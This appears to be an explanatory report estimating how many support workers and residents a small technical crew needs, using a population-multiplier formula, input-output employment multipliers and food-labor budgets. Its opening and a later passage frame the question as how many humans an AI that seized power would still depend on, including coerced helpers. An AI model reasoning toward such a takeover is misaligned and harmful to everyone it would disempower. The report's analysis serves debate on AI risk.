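# How many support workers a small technical workforce needs

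## The question, the terms and a formula for people per core worker

A small technical crew can run a power station, a mine or a data center, but it relies on other people to grow and cook its food, heat its housing, treat its injuries, teach its children and haul in whatever the site cannot make. This work is support labor, and armies, polar programs, mining companies and regional planners have all had to estimate how much of it an operation requires. The basic question is how many people must exist for, say, 3,000 technicians to keep some set of infrastructure running. The arithmetic is short, and the main difficulty is deciding whose labor to count.

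People who study AI takeover, in which AI systems seize power from humans, have begun to ask the same question. An AI that seized power would still run on chips and electricity that people produce, in buildings that people repair. AI Impacts, a research group, has argued on these grounds that an AI that killed everyone would also destroy the grid and the chip supply that sustain it. Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation organization METR, thinks AI systems could plausibly control the world while still depending on humans for key physical tasks. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, disagree about how many humans AI systems would need. Cotra guesses that today's systems need tens of millions of people but can imagine the figure falling to thousands, at which point a small group of coerced or willing helpers might be enough. Lee expects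 it to stay well above thousands.

### Core workers, support workers and the boundary

*Core workers* are people who directly operate or repair the infrastructure. At a hydroelectric station a day's drive from the nearest city, they are the technicians who run and repair the turbines. *Support workers* keep core workers, other support workers and their families fed, housed, treated, transported, supplied or administered. At the station, they include the canteen cook, the clinic nurse and the driver who delivers groceries. The *support ratio* is the number of support workers divided by the number of core workers. The *population multiplier* is the number of all residents, including children and spouses without jobs, divided by the number of core workers. The population multiplier is the figure that answers the question about the 3,000 technicians.

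The farmer who grew the groceries may live 500 miles from the station, and the factory that built the farmer's tractor may be farther away. Whether these people are counted depends on the *boundary*, the line around the labor included in the count, which can be drawn around the site, the region, the country or the world. Labor that serves the site from outside the boundary is *off-site support*. If the boundary is the station's gate, the farmer and the tractor factory's workers are off-site support and add nothing to the support ratio, however much the station depends on them.

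Churchill Falls, in Labrador, is a real place of this sort. According to the town's website, *Churchill Falls*, the community dates to 1967, when construction of the generating station began, and its amenities include a school, grocery store, hotel, restaurant, library, curling club and swimming pool. The power company owns the town. Newfoundland and Labrador Hydro's *Churchill Falls* (2023) says that running the station takes a skilled technical workforce and "an equal amount of dedication and skill" from support workers in the town. The phrase is praise for the support workers and does not mean that the two groups are equal in number. The population is about 650, according to Churchill Falls' *The Power of Community*. That figure includes the children in the school and the staff of the grocery store, but not the people elsewhere who grew, packed or shipped what the store sells, so dividing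 650 by the number of technicians would give a population multiplier for the town only.

### Deriving the formula

Let N be the number of residents inside the boundary, p the share of them who work, and a the number of support workers each resident requires. If a is 0.4, every 100 residents require 40 support workers among them.

The number of people who work is pN. The number who must do support work is aN. Whoever is left over can do core work, so the number of core workers is

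C = pN − aN = (p − a)N.

Dividing both sides by C and by (p − a) gives the population multiplier:

N/C = 1/(p − a).

There are aN support workers and (p − a)N core workers, so the support ratio is a/(p − a).

The quantity p − a is the share of the population free for core work. If 50 of every 100 residents in a town work and 40 must do support work, the other 10 can work on the turbines, so the town needs ten residents for each technician.

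Urban planners derived the same expression in a different way. In the 1960s Ira Lowry built a model of the Pittsburgh region that splits jobs into "basic" ones, such as industry, whose number the modeler supplies, and "retail" ones (shops, schools, local government), whose number depends on how many people live nearby. The textbook chapter *Land-Use and Transportation Modeling II* gives Lowry's population as fB/(1 − f·Σa), where B is basic employment, f is the number of persons per employee and Σa is the sum of retail workers per resident over every class of service. Since f is 1/p, dividing top and bottom by f turns this into B/(p − a). Lowry's basic workers correspond to core workers. His version also shows that a is a sum of terms for teachers, shopkeepers and so on, each of which can be measured separately.

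Regional economists publish a closely related figure, the employment multiplier, which San José State University defines as the total number of basic and local-serving jobs divided by the number of basic jobs. In the notation used here, it equals p/(p − a), with families left out.

### Why support workers need support

It is tempting to work out what 3,000 technicians eat, hire enough cooks, drivers and nurses for them, and stop. But the cooks eat too. Suppose that everyone in a camp works (p = 1) and that each resident requires 0.9 of a support worker. The 3,000 technicians require 2,700 support workers. Those 2,700 people require another 2,430, who require another 2,187, and so on, each round nine-tenths the size of the one before. The total is

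3,000 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + ...) = 3,000/(1 − 0.9) = 30,000.

Stopping after the first round of support workers gives 5,700 people, less than a fifth of the full total. The running total doesn't pass 27,000 until the 21st round.

Families add people to every round. If half of all residents work and a is 0.4, then 3,000 technicians come with 3,000 dependents, and those 6,000 residents require 2,400 support workers. The support workers bring 2,400 dependents, and these 4,800 newcomers require 1,920 more support workers. Each round is 0.8 times the size of the last, and the total is again 30,000 residents. Lowry's model repeats the same loop, in which new shops employ people, those people need homes, and the new households need more shops. The textbook chapter describes a 1966 version by Garin that replaces the repetition with a single matrix calculation.

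Four cases show how the two inputs work together.

| Share who work (p) | Support workers per resident (a) | Support ratio | Population multiplier | People needed for 3,000 technicians |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.67 | about 2 | about 3 | about 9,000 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 9 | 10 | 30,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 5 | 15,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 4 | 10 | 30,000 |

The cases with p = 1 resemble a camp of adults who all have jobs, and those with p = 0.5 resemble a town with children, retired people and spouses at home. A place with a lower support ratio can still need a larger population. The town with a = 0.3 has 1.5 support workers per technician, fewer than the camp with a = 0.67, yet it needs five residents per technician where the camp needs three. The camp with a = 0.9 and the town with a = 0.4 have the same population multiplier, although the camp has more than twice as many support workers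 per technician. Applying an army's support ratio to a town gives the wrong population unless p changes too, because nearly everybody in an army has a post.

The population multiplier grows without limit as a approaches p. With p at 0.5, raising a from 0.4 to 0.45 takes the multiplier from 10 to 20, and raising it to 0.49 takes it to 100. At a = 0.5, the residents' own upkeep takes every worker in town, leaving none for core work. Adding residents does not help, because each newcomer adds as much support work as labor. If a exceeds p, the town cannot maintain itself and has to bring in goods from outside, live off its stocks or shrink.

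The same steepness makes the answer sensitive to errors in the inputs. Suppose a careful survey estimates a at 0.45, plus or minus 0.02, in a population where half the people work. The multiplier is then between 14 and 33, and 3,000 technicians need a population of between about 43,000 and 100,000. An uncertainty of a few percent in a, which would be respectable in most labor surveys, leaves the answer uncertain by a factor of more than two.

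### Moving the boundary outward

The value of a depends on where the boundary lies, because each move outward includes some support that was previously off-site. In the hydroelectric station example, there are 100 technicians and half of all residents work. The numbers here are invented and only illustrate the pattern.

If the boundary is drawn around the station and its town, the support workers are the cook, the nurse, the driver, the teachers and the shopkeeper. If a is 0.2, the multiplier is 3.3, and the 100 technicians need a population of 333. A regional boundary adds the farmers, the warehouse and the hospital, which might raise a to 0.3 and the population to 500. A national boundary adds the tractor factory, the oil refinery and the drug plant, so a might be 0.4 and the population 1,000. If the boundary also includes the foreign steelworks and the mines that supply it, and a reaches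 0.45, the population is 2,000. The population multiplier rises from about 3 to 20, although the same 100 people are fixing the same turbines.

Distant labor has a large effect on the number of people needed. Raising it from 0.2 to 0.3 adds 167 people, while raising it from 0.4 to 0.45, half as large a step, adds 1,000. This happens because the steelworkers need food too, and by that stage almost everyone is already working to supply everyone else.

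Another difficulty arises once the boundary reaches the tractor factory. The factory sells to thousands of farms, and only a sliver of its output goes to the farms that feed the station. While the wider economy exists, it is fair to count only that share of the factory's labor toward the station, perhaps a few days of one worker's year. Without that economy, the station would need its own tractor factory with a minimum crew, or it would have to farm without tractors. How much labor the station uses and how many people must exist for it to run are therefore separate questions, and the second can have a far larger answer. The AI debate is about the second. Cotra would like to know how many people could die today without affecting the AIs, and she can't find that number by dividing up the labor of a working economy.

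Clara Collier, who moderated the conversation between Cotra and Lee, found it very hard to separate the chips and energy that directly support AI from the rest of the economy, because someone has to mine the ores and manage the logistics, and thousands of component parts are involved. A count of the workers at a power station in Labrador can at least stop at the gate. For chips, any stopping point short of the whole economy has to be justified, and two people who agree on the facts can differ by orders of magnitude because they chose different stopping points.

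### Fixed minimum staff

In the formula, support labor is proportional to population, but some support work does not scale that way. A camp that wants a doctor needs one whether it has 20 residents or 500. The doctor adds 0.05 to a in the camp of 20 and only 0.002 in the camp of 500.

The formula can take this in with one more letter. Let F be the fixed minimum staff, the posts that somebody must fill whatever the size of the place. The workers now divide into core workers, fixed staff and proportional support workers, so pN = C + F + aN, and

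N = (C + F)/(p − a).

Suppose everyone in a camp works, a = 0.5, and there are five fixed posts, say a doctor, a radio operator, a storekeeper, a vehicle mechanic and a leader. With five core workers the camp needs (5 + 5)/0.5 = 20 people, or four per core worker. With 245 core workers it needs (245 + 5)/0.5 = 500 people, or slightly over two per core worker. The difference comes entirely from spreading the same five posts over more core workers.

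The International Space Station offers an unusually clean measurement of support work. In the National Academies' *Conclusions and Recommendations*, a task group reviewing the station's research found that housekeeping, meaning normal operation and maintenance apart from science, took up 2.5 crew members. The originally planned crew of six or seven would have left 3.5 or 4.5 people for science. NASA had cut the crew to three, which left 0.5, or about 20 hours a week for all the partner countries to share. If research is the core work, a crew of three means six people aboard per full-time researcher, and a crew of seven means about 1.6. The task group estimated that the larger crew would add roughly $5 billion to a $26 billion development cost, so NASA would have had nine times the research labor for about a fifth more money.

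A later estimate points in the same direction. By 2013 six people were living on the station, and the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Efforts to Maximize Research on the International Space Station* (2013) reported the program office's estimate that a seventh could add about 33 research hours a week, a 94 percent increase in research time for a sixth more crew. The baseline of about 35 hours appears to cover only NASA's research, so the estimate is not exactly comparable with the earlier figures. Both sets of figures count only the people aboard and leave out a great deal of off-site support. Food, spare parts and clothing arrived by rocket, and the station cost NASA almost $3 billion a year to operate.

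Lowry's model has a rule for the same problem. It places a given type of shop in a district only if the district can support one of some minimum size, so the number of jobs is either zero or above that minimum. Zero is harmless in a district of Pittsburgh, because residents can shop in the next district. An isolated settlement has no neighboring district to rely on, so it either keeps a doctor who is idle much of the time or has no doctor.

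Labor that depends on the machinery also fits better under F than under a. Rewinding a generator takes the same crew whether the town has 300 people or 3,000. If the boundary includes the workshop that does this work, its workers belong in the count, along with their families and the cooks who feed them.

### Part-time work and unpaid work

Small places get around the minimum partly by giving one person several jobs. In Churchill Falls, a single manager runs most town services, including housing, seasonal accommodation, recreation, the grocery store and the vehicle fleet, according to Newfoundland and Labrador Hydro's *Get to Know*. He has a team under him, but a larger town might well have a separate manager for each service. Counting job titles would overstate the support labor in such a town, but counting heads can understate it, because a technician who cooks on Sundays is counted only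 as a core worker. Counting hours and converting them into full-time posts avoids both mistakes.

Combining jobs has drawbacks. The National Academies task group warned against splitting the station's 20 weekly research hours among several astronauts, because small allotments carry overhead and science goes best when a crew member trains in depth and spends a substantial part of the mission on it. Similarly, one person working as nurse, cook and storekeeper costs less than three people but would probably do all three jobs worse.

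Unpaid work causes a subtler error. A canteen cook who makes dinner counts as a support worker and raises a, while a spouse who makes the same dinner at home counts as a resident who does not work and lowers p. This is one reason to be wary of comparing camps with towns, since part of the apparent difference in how many people work may be a difference in who gets paid for cooking.

### Needed or merely customary

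A measured support ratio includes some work that people could do without. Churchill Falls has a curling club and a swimming pool, and its turbines would turn without either, at least for a while. But the company describes the town's purpose as providing a "safe, sustainable quality of life for employees and their families" as well as serving the station. A company that wants skilled people to stay in Labrador may be right to treat a pool as part of the cost of having technicians.

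Customary jobs raise the value of a measured at a real site above the strict minimum, while off-site support lowers it below the true total. These errors partly offset each other, and the ratio alone doesn't show how large each one is. A town with a generous recreation program and no farms could have the same ratio as an austere town that grows its own potatoes.

Which support workers a crew needs depends on how long the arrangement has to last. A crew can go without a dentist for a month and without a school for several years. Over thirty years, though, the technicians retire, and the crew needs a school to train their replacements.

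## Input-output employment multipliers and why they mislead for isolated sites

Regional economists publish employment multipliers, which estimate how many other jobs go with each job in an industry. The Economic Policy Institute's *Updated employment multipliers for the U.S. economy* (Bivens, 2019) estimates that every 100 jobs in electric power go with 564 jobs elsewhere in the United States. Read as a support ratio, that would mean 3,000 technicians need about 17,000 support workers. The estimate is careful arithmetic on official data, but because of how economists calculate it, it doesn't measure how many support workers the technicians need.

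### The input-output table and the Leontief inverse

An input-output table records what every industry buys from every other industry in a year, with sellers in rows and buyers in columns. The national table of the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) covers nearly 400 industries, according to the bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Dividing each purchase by the buying industry's total output gives the coefficient matrix, A. The entry in row i and column j is the amount that industry j buys from industry i to produce one dollar of output.

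Two industries are enough to illustrate the method. The numbers here are invented.

| Bought from | Per $1 of power produced | Per $1 of services produced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Services | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Suppose final users (households, governments, exporters) want another $1 million of power. The stations must produce that million, plus $0.1 million of power that they use themselves, and buy $0.3 million of services. Producing that extra power and those services requires another $0.07 million of power and $0.06 million of services. The next round adds $0.019 million of power and $0.027 million of services, and the rounds keep shrinking. The camp has the same kind of loop, because its cooks also need cooks to feed them.

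Economists skip the rounds by solving for the total. If x is the list of industry outputs and f the list of final demands, then every industry has to produce enough for other industries and for final users, so x = Ax + f. Rearranging gives

x = (I − A)⁻¹f,

where I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. The term (I − A)⁻¹ is the Leontief inverse, named after the economist Wassily Leontief, and it equals the sum of all the rounds, I + A + A² + A³ and so on. For the two-industry economy it comes to

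| Output required | Per $1 of final demand for power | Per $1 of final demand for services |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power | 1.2 | 0.27 |
| Services | 0.4 | 1.2 |

Suppose power needs 2 jobs per $1 million of output and services need 10. Another $1 million of final demand for power requires $1.2 million of power, which takes 2.4 jobs, and $0.4 million of services, which takes 4 jobs. Dividing the total of 6.4 jobs by the 2 needed to produce the original $1 million gives an employment multiplier of 3.2.

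Automation can raise the multiplier even as total employment falls. If the power stations cut their crews from 2 jobs per $1 million to 1, the total falls from 6.4 jobs to 5.2, but the multiplier rises from 3.2 to 5.2 because the total is divided by half as many direct jobs. The Economic Policy Institute similarly compares two imaginary industries that each support 11 jobs per $1 million. One has 1 direct job and 10 supplier jobs, and the other has 5 direct jobs and 6 supplier jobs. A high multiplier may therefore reflect a small crew more than a large amount of support work.

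### Type I and Type II multipliers

The 3.2 is a Type I multiplier, which covers direct jobs (those in the industry itself) and indirect jobs (those at its suppliers, their suppliers and so on). A Type II multiplier adds induced jobs, which exist because direct and indirect workers spend their wages. Economists calculate it by adding a row and a column for households to the matrix, treating them as an industry that sells labor and buys consumer goods.

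In the two-industry economy, suppose that every worker spends $30,000 a year on services. Each $1 million of spending on services supports 12.5 jobs, including jobs at suppliers, so each worker's spending supports about 0.38 of another job. Spending from that 0.38 of a job supports another 0.38 × 0.38 of a job, and so on. The 6.4 jobs grow to 10.3, and the Type II multiplier is 5.1. This calculation resembles N/C = 1/(p − a), since both add up an endless series of people who need other people, but it is based on spending, not on needs as the formula is.

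The household row is also hard to fill in. Input-output accounts record the wages, profits and rents that each industry pays, but not how much of the profit and rent goes to local households. A mine's profits, for example, may go to shareholders on another continent. Emonts-Holley, Ross and Swales (2021) point out in *Estimating Induced Effects in IO Impact Analysis* that there is no standard way to calculate Type II multipliers. They compared five published methods with a benchmark built from fuller accounts for Scotland and the whole UK, and found that the choice of method makes a material difference to the result.

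### How models handle purchases from outside the region

The calculation so far assumes that every supplier is inside the region. If half of all services come from outside, the region's own coefficients for services fall from 0.3 to 0.15 and from 0.1 to 0.05, and the Type I multiplier for power falls from 3.2 to about 2.06. If all services come from outside, it falls to about 1.11, and the 0.11 above 1 comes only from the power that the stations use themselves.

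If the outside firms work in the same way as the local ones, $1 million of power still takes 6.4 jobs worldwide. All 6.4 are in the region in the original case, 4.1 in the second, and 2.2 in the third. The rest are off-site support, and the money that pays for them is leakage, spending that leaves the region and drops out of its multiplier.

Few regions have surveyed their own purchases, so economists usually start with the national table and estimate how much each region buys locally. Bess and Ambargis (2011), in *Input-Output Models for Impact Analysis*, explain how BEA, where both worked, does this in its regional model, RIMS II. For most industries BEA calculates a location quotient:

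location quotient = (industry's share of regional earnings) / (industry's share of national earnings).

If the quotient is 1 or more, BEA assumes the region can supply itself and uses the national coefficient. If it is below 1, BEA multiplies the national coefficient by the quotient. If services earn 15 percent of income in the region and 30 percent nationally, the quotient is 0.5, which produces the halved coefficients above.

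The location quotient measures how much of an industry a region has, not whether local firms supply the site. Bess and Ambargis give the case of a warehouse that hires its cleaners from outside a region full of cleaning firms. Economists call this cross-hauling. The model assigns the work to the local cleaners, so the multiplier comes out too high. The same problem could arise with repairs in a remote hydroelectric town. If the town has one busy machine shop, repair work may make up a larger share of earnings there than in the country as a whole. The model would then credit the town with all the repairs the station buys, including a generator rewinding done in a city 500 miles away.

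### Fixed proportions, unlimited supply and no feedback

Input-output models also assume that inputs stay in fixed proportions, so an industry that doubles its output must double its purchases and its workforce. Bess and Ambargis mention an amusement park that adds a rollercoaster and sells more tickets without hiring many more staff, in which case a multiplier overstates the new jobs. The models also assume that all firms in an industry use the same mix of inputs, so they count electricity purchases from the local utility even for a winery that buys none because it has its own solar panels.

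Input-output models assume that supply is unlimited. If a clothing maker needs more workers, it can hire them at the current wage without taking them from other firms. This may be a fair approximation in a region with unemployment, but it is wrong at a site that has to fly in every electrician, because the number of available workers is what is in question.

RIMS II also covers one region at a time and leaves out feedback between regions. If a school in region A buys windows from a factory in region B, A's multiplier excludes the purchase. If the factory then hires an accountant in A, the multiplier excludes that job too. Leaving out this feedback lowers the estimate, but Bess and Ambargis say that many of the assumptions can overstate a project's effects, so many analysts treat the results as upper bounds.

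Employment multipliers bound the number of jobs that a project adds to a region, but they do not give an upper bound on the labor that a power station requires. A station that buys all its services from outside has a Type I multiplier of 1.11, but the labor behind its power is almost three times as large.

### Errors at an isolated site

Bess and Ambargis note that smaller and less diversified regions usually have smaller multipliers, because they import more. In a Kansas City example from the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Regional Multipliers* (1997), an extra dollar of demand for farm products and related services leads to $1.79 of total output in Jackson County, $2.14 in the metropolitan area and $2.65 in the wider economic area. IMPLAN, a company that sells a widely used input-output model, expects output multipliers of 1 to 2 for a county, 2 to 3 for a state and 2 to 7 for a nation.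 These multipliers are for output rather than jobs, but imports lower both.

At a camp that flies in its food, fuel and spare parts, the regional multiplier would be close to 1. Treating that figure as a support ratio would imply that the camp hardly needs anyone else, although it depends on outsiders for nearly everything. Among sites with similar work, the multiplier tends to fall as dependence on the outside rises. It is even lower for a mine whose workers fly home after each rotation, because they spend most of their wages elsewhere.

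Induced jobs introduce a different error because they depend on what workers spend, not what they need. In the two-industry example, raising each worker's spending from $30,000 to $40,000 raises the Type II multiplier from 5.1 to 6.4, even though the stations run the same turbines with the same crews, whose basic needs haven't changed. Bivens's method calculates induced jobs per 100 direct jobs as 100 times the industry's relative wage times 0.5. An industry that pays twice the average therefore supports twice as many induced jobs through its own workers' spending, although those workers don't need twice as much food.

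IMPLAN's early software, written by the US Forest Service, offered a Type III multiplier that came closer to measuring needs. It based the induced effect on population, so a fast-food worker added as much to that effect as a doctor. IMPLAN has since replaced the Type III multiplier with one based on income, which suits its usual customers because they want to predict spending. But population is a better basis than income for estimating how many cooks 3,000 people need.

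Multipliers also describe a marginal change, such as another $1 million of demand in an economy that already has roads, hospitals and a power grid. They have no term for the fixed minimum staff, F, of a small settlement. If demand falls to $100,000, the two-industry model gives 0.4 of a service worker, which makes sense only where the worker has other customers. Even for existing industries in ordinary regions, Bess and Ambargis advise against using multipliers to estimate an industry's total contribution, since removing an entire industry would probably change the economy in ways the model can't capture. Isolating a site goes further, because it removes every industry outside the gate.

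Adding up multipliers for the power station, its food suppliers, their equipment makers and so on doesn't fix these problems, because it counts the same people repeatedly. With final demand of $10 million each for power and services, the two-industry economy with no outside suppliers has about 29 power jobs and 160 service jobs, or 189 in all. Multiplying the power jobs by 3.2 gives 94, and multiplying the service jobs by their own multiplier of 1.25 gives 201. The sum is about 294 jobs, over 50% more than actually exist. A service worker who serves the power station is counted twice, once among the power industry's indirect jobs and once as a direct job in services. BEA also warns against adding multipliers across regions.

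### Published multipliers for power, mining and data centers

The published figures differ by industry, by region and by what the researchers chose to count. Bivens's national table, paid for by the Alliance for American Manufacturing, adds to the supplier jobs an estimate of the jobs needed to replace worn-out buildings and equipment. Most multipliers leave these jobs out. Ordinary input-output tables treat the purchase of machinery as investment, not as an input to production, so replacing a worn-out generator does not show up in A. The addition matters a great deal for power stations and mines. For electric power, Bivens finds 399 supplier jobs and 165 induced jobs per 100 direct jobs. The induced jobs include public employees whose salaries come from the workers' taxes.

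The National Mining Association's *Economic Contributions of Mining* (2025) is a fact sheet from the American industry's lobby group. It lists 487,586 direct jobs in 2024 and 834,178 indirect and induced ones, or about 2.7 total jobs per direct job. For coal the ratio is 3.2, against 6.0 in Bivens's table, partly because the association counts support contractors and transport workers as direct employees. Only 66,677 of its 98,262 direct coal jobs are held by mine workers. Dividing total coal jobs by mine workers alone would give 4.8.

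The most detailed estimates for data centers come from the accounting firm PwC. Its *Economic Contributions of Data Centers in the United States* (2026), commissioned by the Data Center Coalition, the industry's membership association, attributes 5.5 million jobs in 2024 to about 1 million direct ones.

| Industry | Place and year | Source | Total jobs per direct job |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Electric power | US, published 2019 | Economic Policy Institute | 6.6 |
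| Coal mining | US, published 2019 | Economic Policy Institute | 6.0 |
| Metal ore mining | US, published 2019 | Economic Policy Institute | 5.7 |
| Coal mining | US, 2024 | National Mining Association | 3.2 |
| All mining | US, 2024 | National Mining Association | 2.7 |
| Data centers, with construction and equipment | US, 2024 | PwC | 5.5 |
| Data centers, operations only | US, 2024 | PwC | 3.8 |
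| Data centers, operations only | Wisconsin, 2024 | PwC | 2.7 |
| Data centers, operations only | Wyoming, 2024 | PwC | 1.9 |

The last three rows apply the same method to the same industry. In Wyoming, 1,000 direct jobs go with only 850 indirect and induced jobs in the state from day-to-day operations. Leakage probably accounts for most of the difference from the national figure. Lower pay explains some of it, because it means fewer induced jobs. PwC's figures work out to about $92,000 of labor income per direct job in Wyoming, compared with $164,000 nationally.

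PwC's national multiplier rose from 4.7 in 2023 to 5.5 in 2024, while the number of direct jobs barely changed. Most of the increase came from a jump in construction and equipment purchases, but building new data centers does not increase the number of support workers an existing one needs to keep running. The definition of the industry affects the multiplier even more. PwC's *Economic Contributions of Data Centers in the United States* (2025), the previous edition for the same client, put direct jobs in 2023 at 603,900. The 2026 edition put them at 1,004,780 for the same year because PwC had widened its definition to include data center work done inside other kinds of firms. Both editions put total jobs at about 4.7 million, so the 2023 multiplier fell from 7.8 to 4.7 between editions.

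Virginia has the world's largest concentration of data centers, and estimates of the jobs they support vary there too. *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), by the state legislature's audit commission, JLARC, estimated 74,000 jobs a year, mostly from construction. GMU CARE's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2026), a policy brief from George Mason University, divides that total into 59,000 construction jobs and 15,000 from operations. The Northern Virginia Technology Council, a trade group, claimed over 112,000 jobs for 2025 when it released its own study (NVTC 2026). Growth between the years may explain some of the difference between the two totals. JLARC reports that a typical 250,000-square-foot building has about 50 full-time workers, half of them contractors, and that up to 1,500 people work on the site at the height of construction.

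Researchers can also skip the input-output table and look at what happened to employment after a data center opened. In work summarized in Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* (2026), Dany Bahar and Greg Wright compared places that received a large data center with places where a developer announced one and then canceled it. This is a better comparison than with ordinary counties, because counties that attract data centers were already growing faster. The first large data center raised employment in data processing by 56 percent over a decade, and the estimates imply roughly 100 to 200 jobs in a typical county. (Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft donate to Brookings, which says that donors don't influence its findings.) In a county study reported by Fortune (2026), spillovers were strong in metropolitan counties, while many rural counties saw minimal job growth, which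 is the pattern expected from leakage.

Published multipliers can still be useful to a county deciding whether to offer a tax break. But when a rural county gains only a small number of new jobs, a planner can treat that as evidence of where the supporting work happens and can infer very little from it about how much of that work there is.

### Labor footprints

Labor-footprint studies apply the same mathematics to the whole world economy. The researcher builds a table with a row and a column for every industry in every country, so it includes both a British supermarket's purchases from a Kenyan farm and the farm's purchases of German machinery. Multiplying the Leontief inverse of this table by the goods a country consumes, and then by the labor per dollar of output in each industry, gives all the work behind that consumption, wherever people do it. Because the table covers every country,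 no spending leaks out of it. This makes it a much better tool than a regional multiplier for estimating how much labor a crew depends on.

*Who's afraid of Virginia Wu?* (2021) applies the method to the United States between 1995 and 2008, then tests whether the country could do without trade. The researchers add together American industry's purchases from all countries, so that a dollar of cars needs as much steel as before but the steel has to be American. They also convert foreign workers into American equivalents by wage. If Indian car workers earn half as much as American ones, 360 of them count as 180 Americans. They conclude that the United States consumes more labor than it has and could not be self-sufficient at that level of consumption under realistic assumptions. The test favors self-sufficiency, since it assumes the country would keep the productivity it reached through trade.

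Hickel, Hanbury Lemos and Barbour (2024), in *Unequal exchange of labour in the world economy*, estimate that in 2021 the rich countries of the "global North" received 826 billion more hours of embodied labor from poorer countries than they sent back. At 2,000 hours a year, that is the full-time work of about 413 million people.

*The labour and resource use requirements of a good life for all* (McElroy and O'Neill, 2024) calculates that what British residents consumed in 2012 took 68 hours of paid work a week per person of working age, assuming that each person works 80 percent of the years between 15 and 64 and takes the legal minimum of holiday. People in Britain worked about 27 hours a week in the same units, so people abroad did most of the work. With a 40-hour week, no imports and the same methods of production, upkeep alone would take more labor than the population could supply. In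 the formula, a would exceed p, and no one would be available to run a power station.

The paper also models two ways of living that require less work. A "good life" scenario, based on what British focus groups considered the minimum acceptable standard, takes 53 hours a week, still more than a 40-hour week allows. A "decent living" scenario takes 26 hours, which leaves 14 hours for core work, or about 1.9 support workers per technician. At that ratio, 3,000 technicians would need a total workforce of about 8,600, plus children, retirees and others without jobs. A later version of the paper puts the decent-living figure at 18 hours, which alone would cut the support ratio to about 0.8 and the workforce to about 5,500.

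I would not put much weight on either number, and neither would anyone who reads the list of things the scenario excludes.

The decent-living scenario has no spending on furniture, police, fire departments, courts or care work, and education stops after nine years. It also has no spending on replacing worn-out buildings and machines, which takes up about a fifth of the budget in the good-life scenario. The 26 hours therefore apply to people who are using up equipment that others made. Spare parts for the turbines would add to those hours.

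Footprints also share a limitation with multipliers. McElroy and O'Neill assume that the world economy keeps its present makeup, so, as with the tractor factory, their figures count only each consumer's share of a factory's labor, not the minimum crew needed to run it.

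## Labor needed to feed a small population

Food production is the easiest support labor to estimate because people need a fairly fixed amount of energy each day. Suppose a town of 10,000 residents eats 2,500 kcal per person per day and must grow all its own food.

### A calorie budget for 10,000 people

At 2,500 kcal a day each, the town's 10,000 people need about 9.1 billion kcal a year. Whole wheat has roughly 3,300 kcal per kilogram, so about 2,770 tonnes would be enough. At 3 tonnes per hectare, the town has to harvest about 920 hectares. If a mechanized farm spends 10 labor-hours on each hectare, the work takes about 9,200 hours a year, and fewer than five people working 2,000 hours a year could do it.

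A yield of 3 tonnes is a little below the recent world average, and good farms in northwestern Europe get more than twice as much. The 10 hours are a less certain assumption, but even if they were tripled, the town would need only 14 grain farmers. Timing matters more, because if a combine harvester covers 25 hectares a day and the weather allows two weeks for the harvest, the farm needs three combines working at once, along with drivers to haul the grain away. The town would have to borrow workers from other jobs for those two weeks.

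This diet is unappealing, and the budget omits seed, storage losses, milk and vegetables. Holding back 150 kg per hectare for next year's seed and losing a tenth of the rest to damp, mice and spillage raises the area to about 1,080 hectares. Half a liter of milk a day for each resident would supply protein and about 320 kcal. At 6,000 liters per cow per year, that takes about 300 cows. If the cows need 4 kcal of fodder for every kcal of milk, the cropland grows to about 1,500 hectares. Adding 300 grams of vegetables per person per day takes less than 40 more hectares, but they take a long time to tend and pick.

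| Work | Assumption | Full-time workers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grain and fodder | 1,500 hectares at 10 hours each | 7.5 |
| Cows | 300 cows at 50 hours each per year | 7.5 |
| Vegetables | 36 hectares at 500 hours each | 9 |
| Total | | 24 |

The vegetables take more labor than the grain and fodder on a fortieth of the land.

American farm employment provides a rough check. *Agriculture and its related industries provide 10.4 percent of U.S. employment* (Kassel 2023), a US Department of Agriculture (USDA) summary, reports about 2.6 million on-farm jobs in 2022. For a population of about 333 million, that is 78 jobs per 10,000 residents, about three times the estimate of 24. Part of the gap reflects extra work, since American farms also raise beef, fruit, cotton and crops for export. The rest comes from counting part-time jobs as whole ones. Even the higher figure is less than 1 percent of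 the population.

### The rest of the food system

Those few farm workers depend on people who make fertilizer and pesticides, refine diesel, build tractors, stock spare parts and breed seed. After the harvest, other people mill the grain, chill the milk, drive the trucks and cook. Mechanization moved much of the work off the farm, so counting only farm workers leaves it out.

Only part of that labor appears in food employment statistics. Kassel counts 22.1 million jobs in farming, food and related industries, or more than seven off-farm jobs for each job on a farm. The table converts the national counts into jobs per 10,000 Americans. The figure for food factories is based on 1.7 million jobs in 2021, from the USDA Economic Research Service's *Ag and Food Sectors and the Economy*.

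| Part of the food system | US jobs (millions) | Jobs per 10,000 residents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Farms | 2.6 | 78 |
| Food and beverage factories | 1.7 | 51 |
| Restaurants, canteens and bars | 12.7 | 381 |
| Food stores, textiles, forestry, fishing and others | about 5.1 | about 150 |
| Total | 22.1 | about 660 |

Restaurants, canteens and bars employ almost five times as many people as farms do. Food services also supplied 38.6 cents of the value in each dollar Americans spent on domestically produced food in 2024, compared with 6.7 cents from farms, according to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Summary Findings*.

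The table both overcounts and undercounts the labor needed to feed people. It includes textile workers, who don't produce food, and omits parents who cook at home. USDA's list of related industries also leaves out fertilizer plants, oil refineries and tractor factories, which supply the largest off-site inputs to farming.

The American Farm Bureau Federation, a farm lobby, cites a wider count of more than 24 million direct jobs, about 15 percent of the national total, and another 24 million in industries that support or benefit from the food system. Most of the gap between that 15 percent and USDA's 10.4 percent comes from the denominator, since the two shares imply totals of about 160 million and 212 million American jobs. The second 24 million is a multiplier estimate, so it doesn't show how many people the food system requires.

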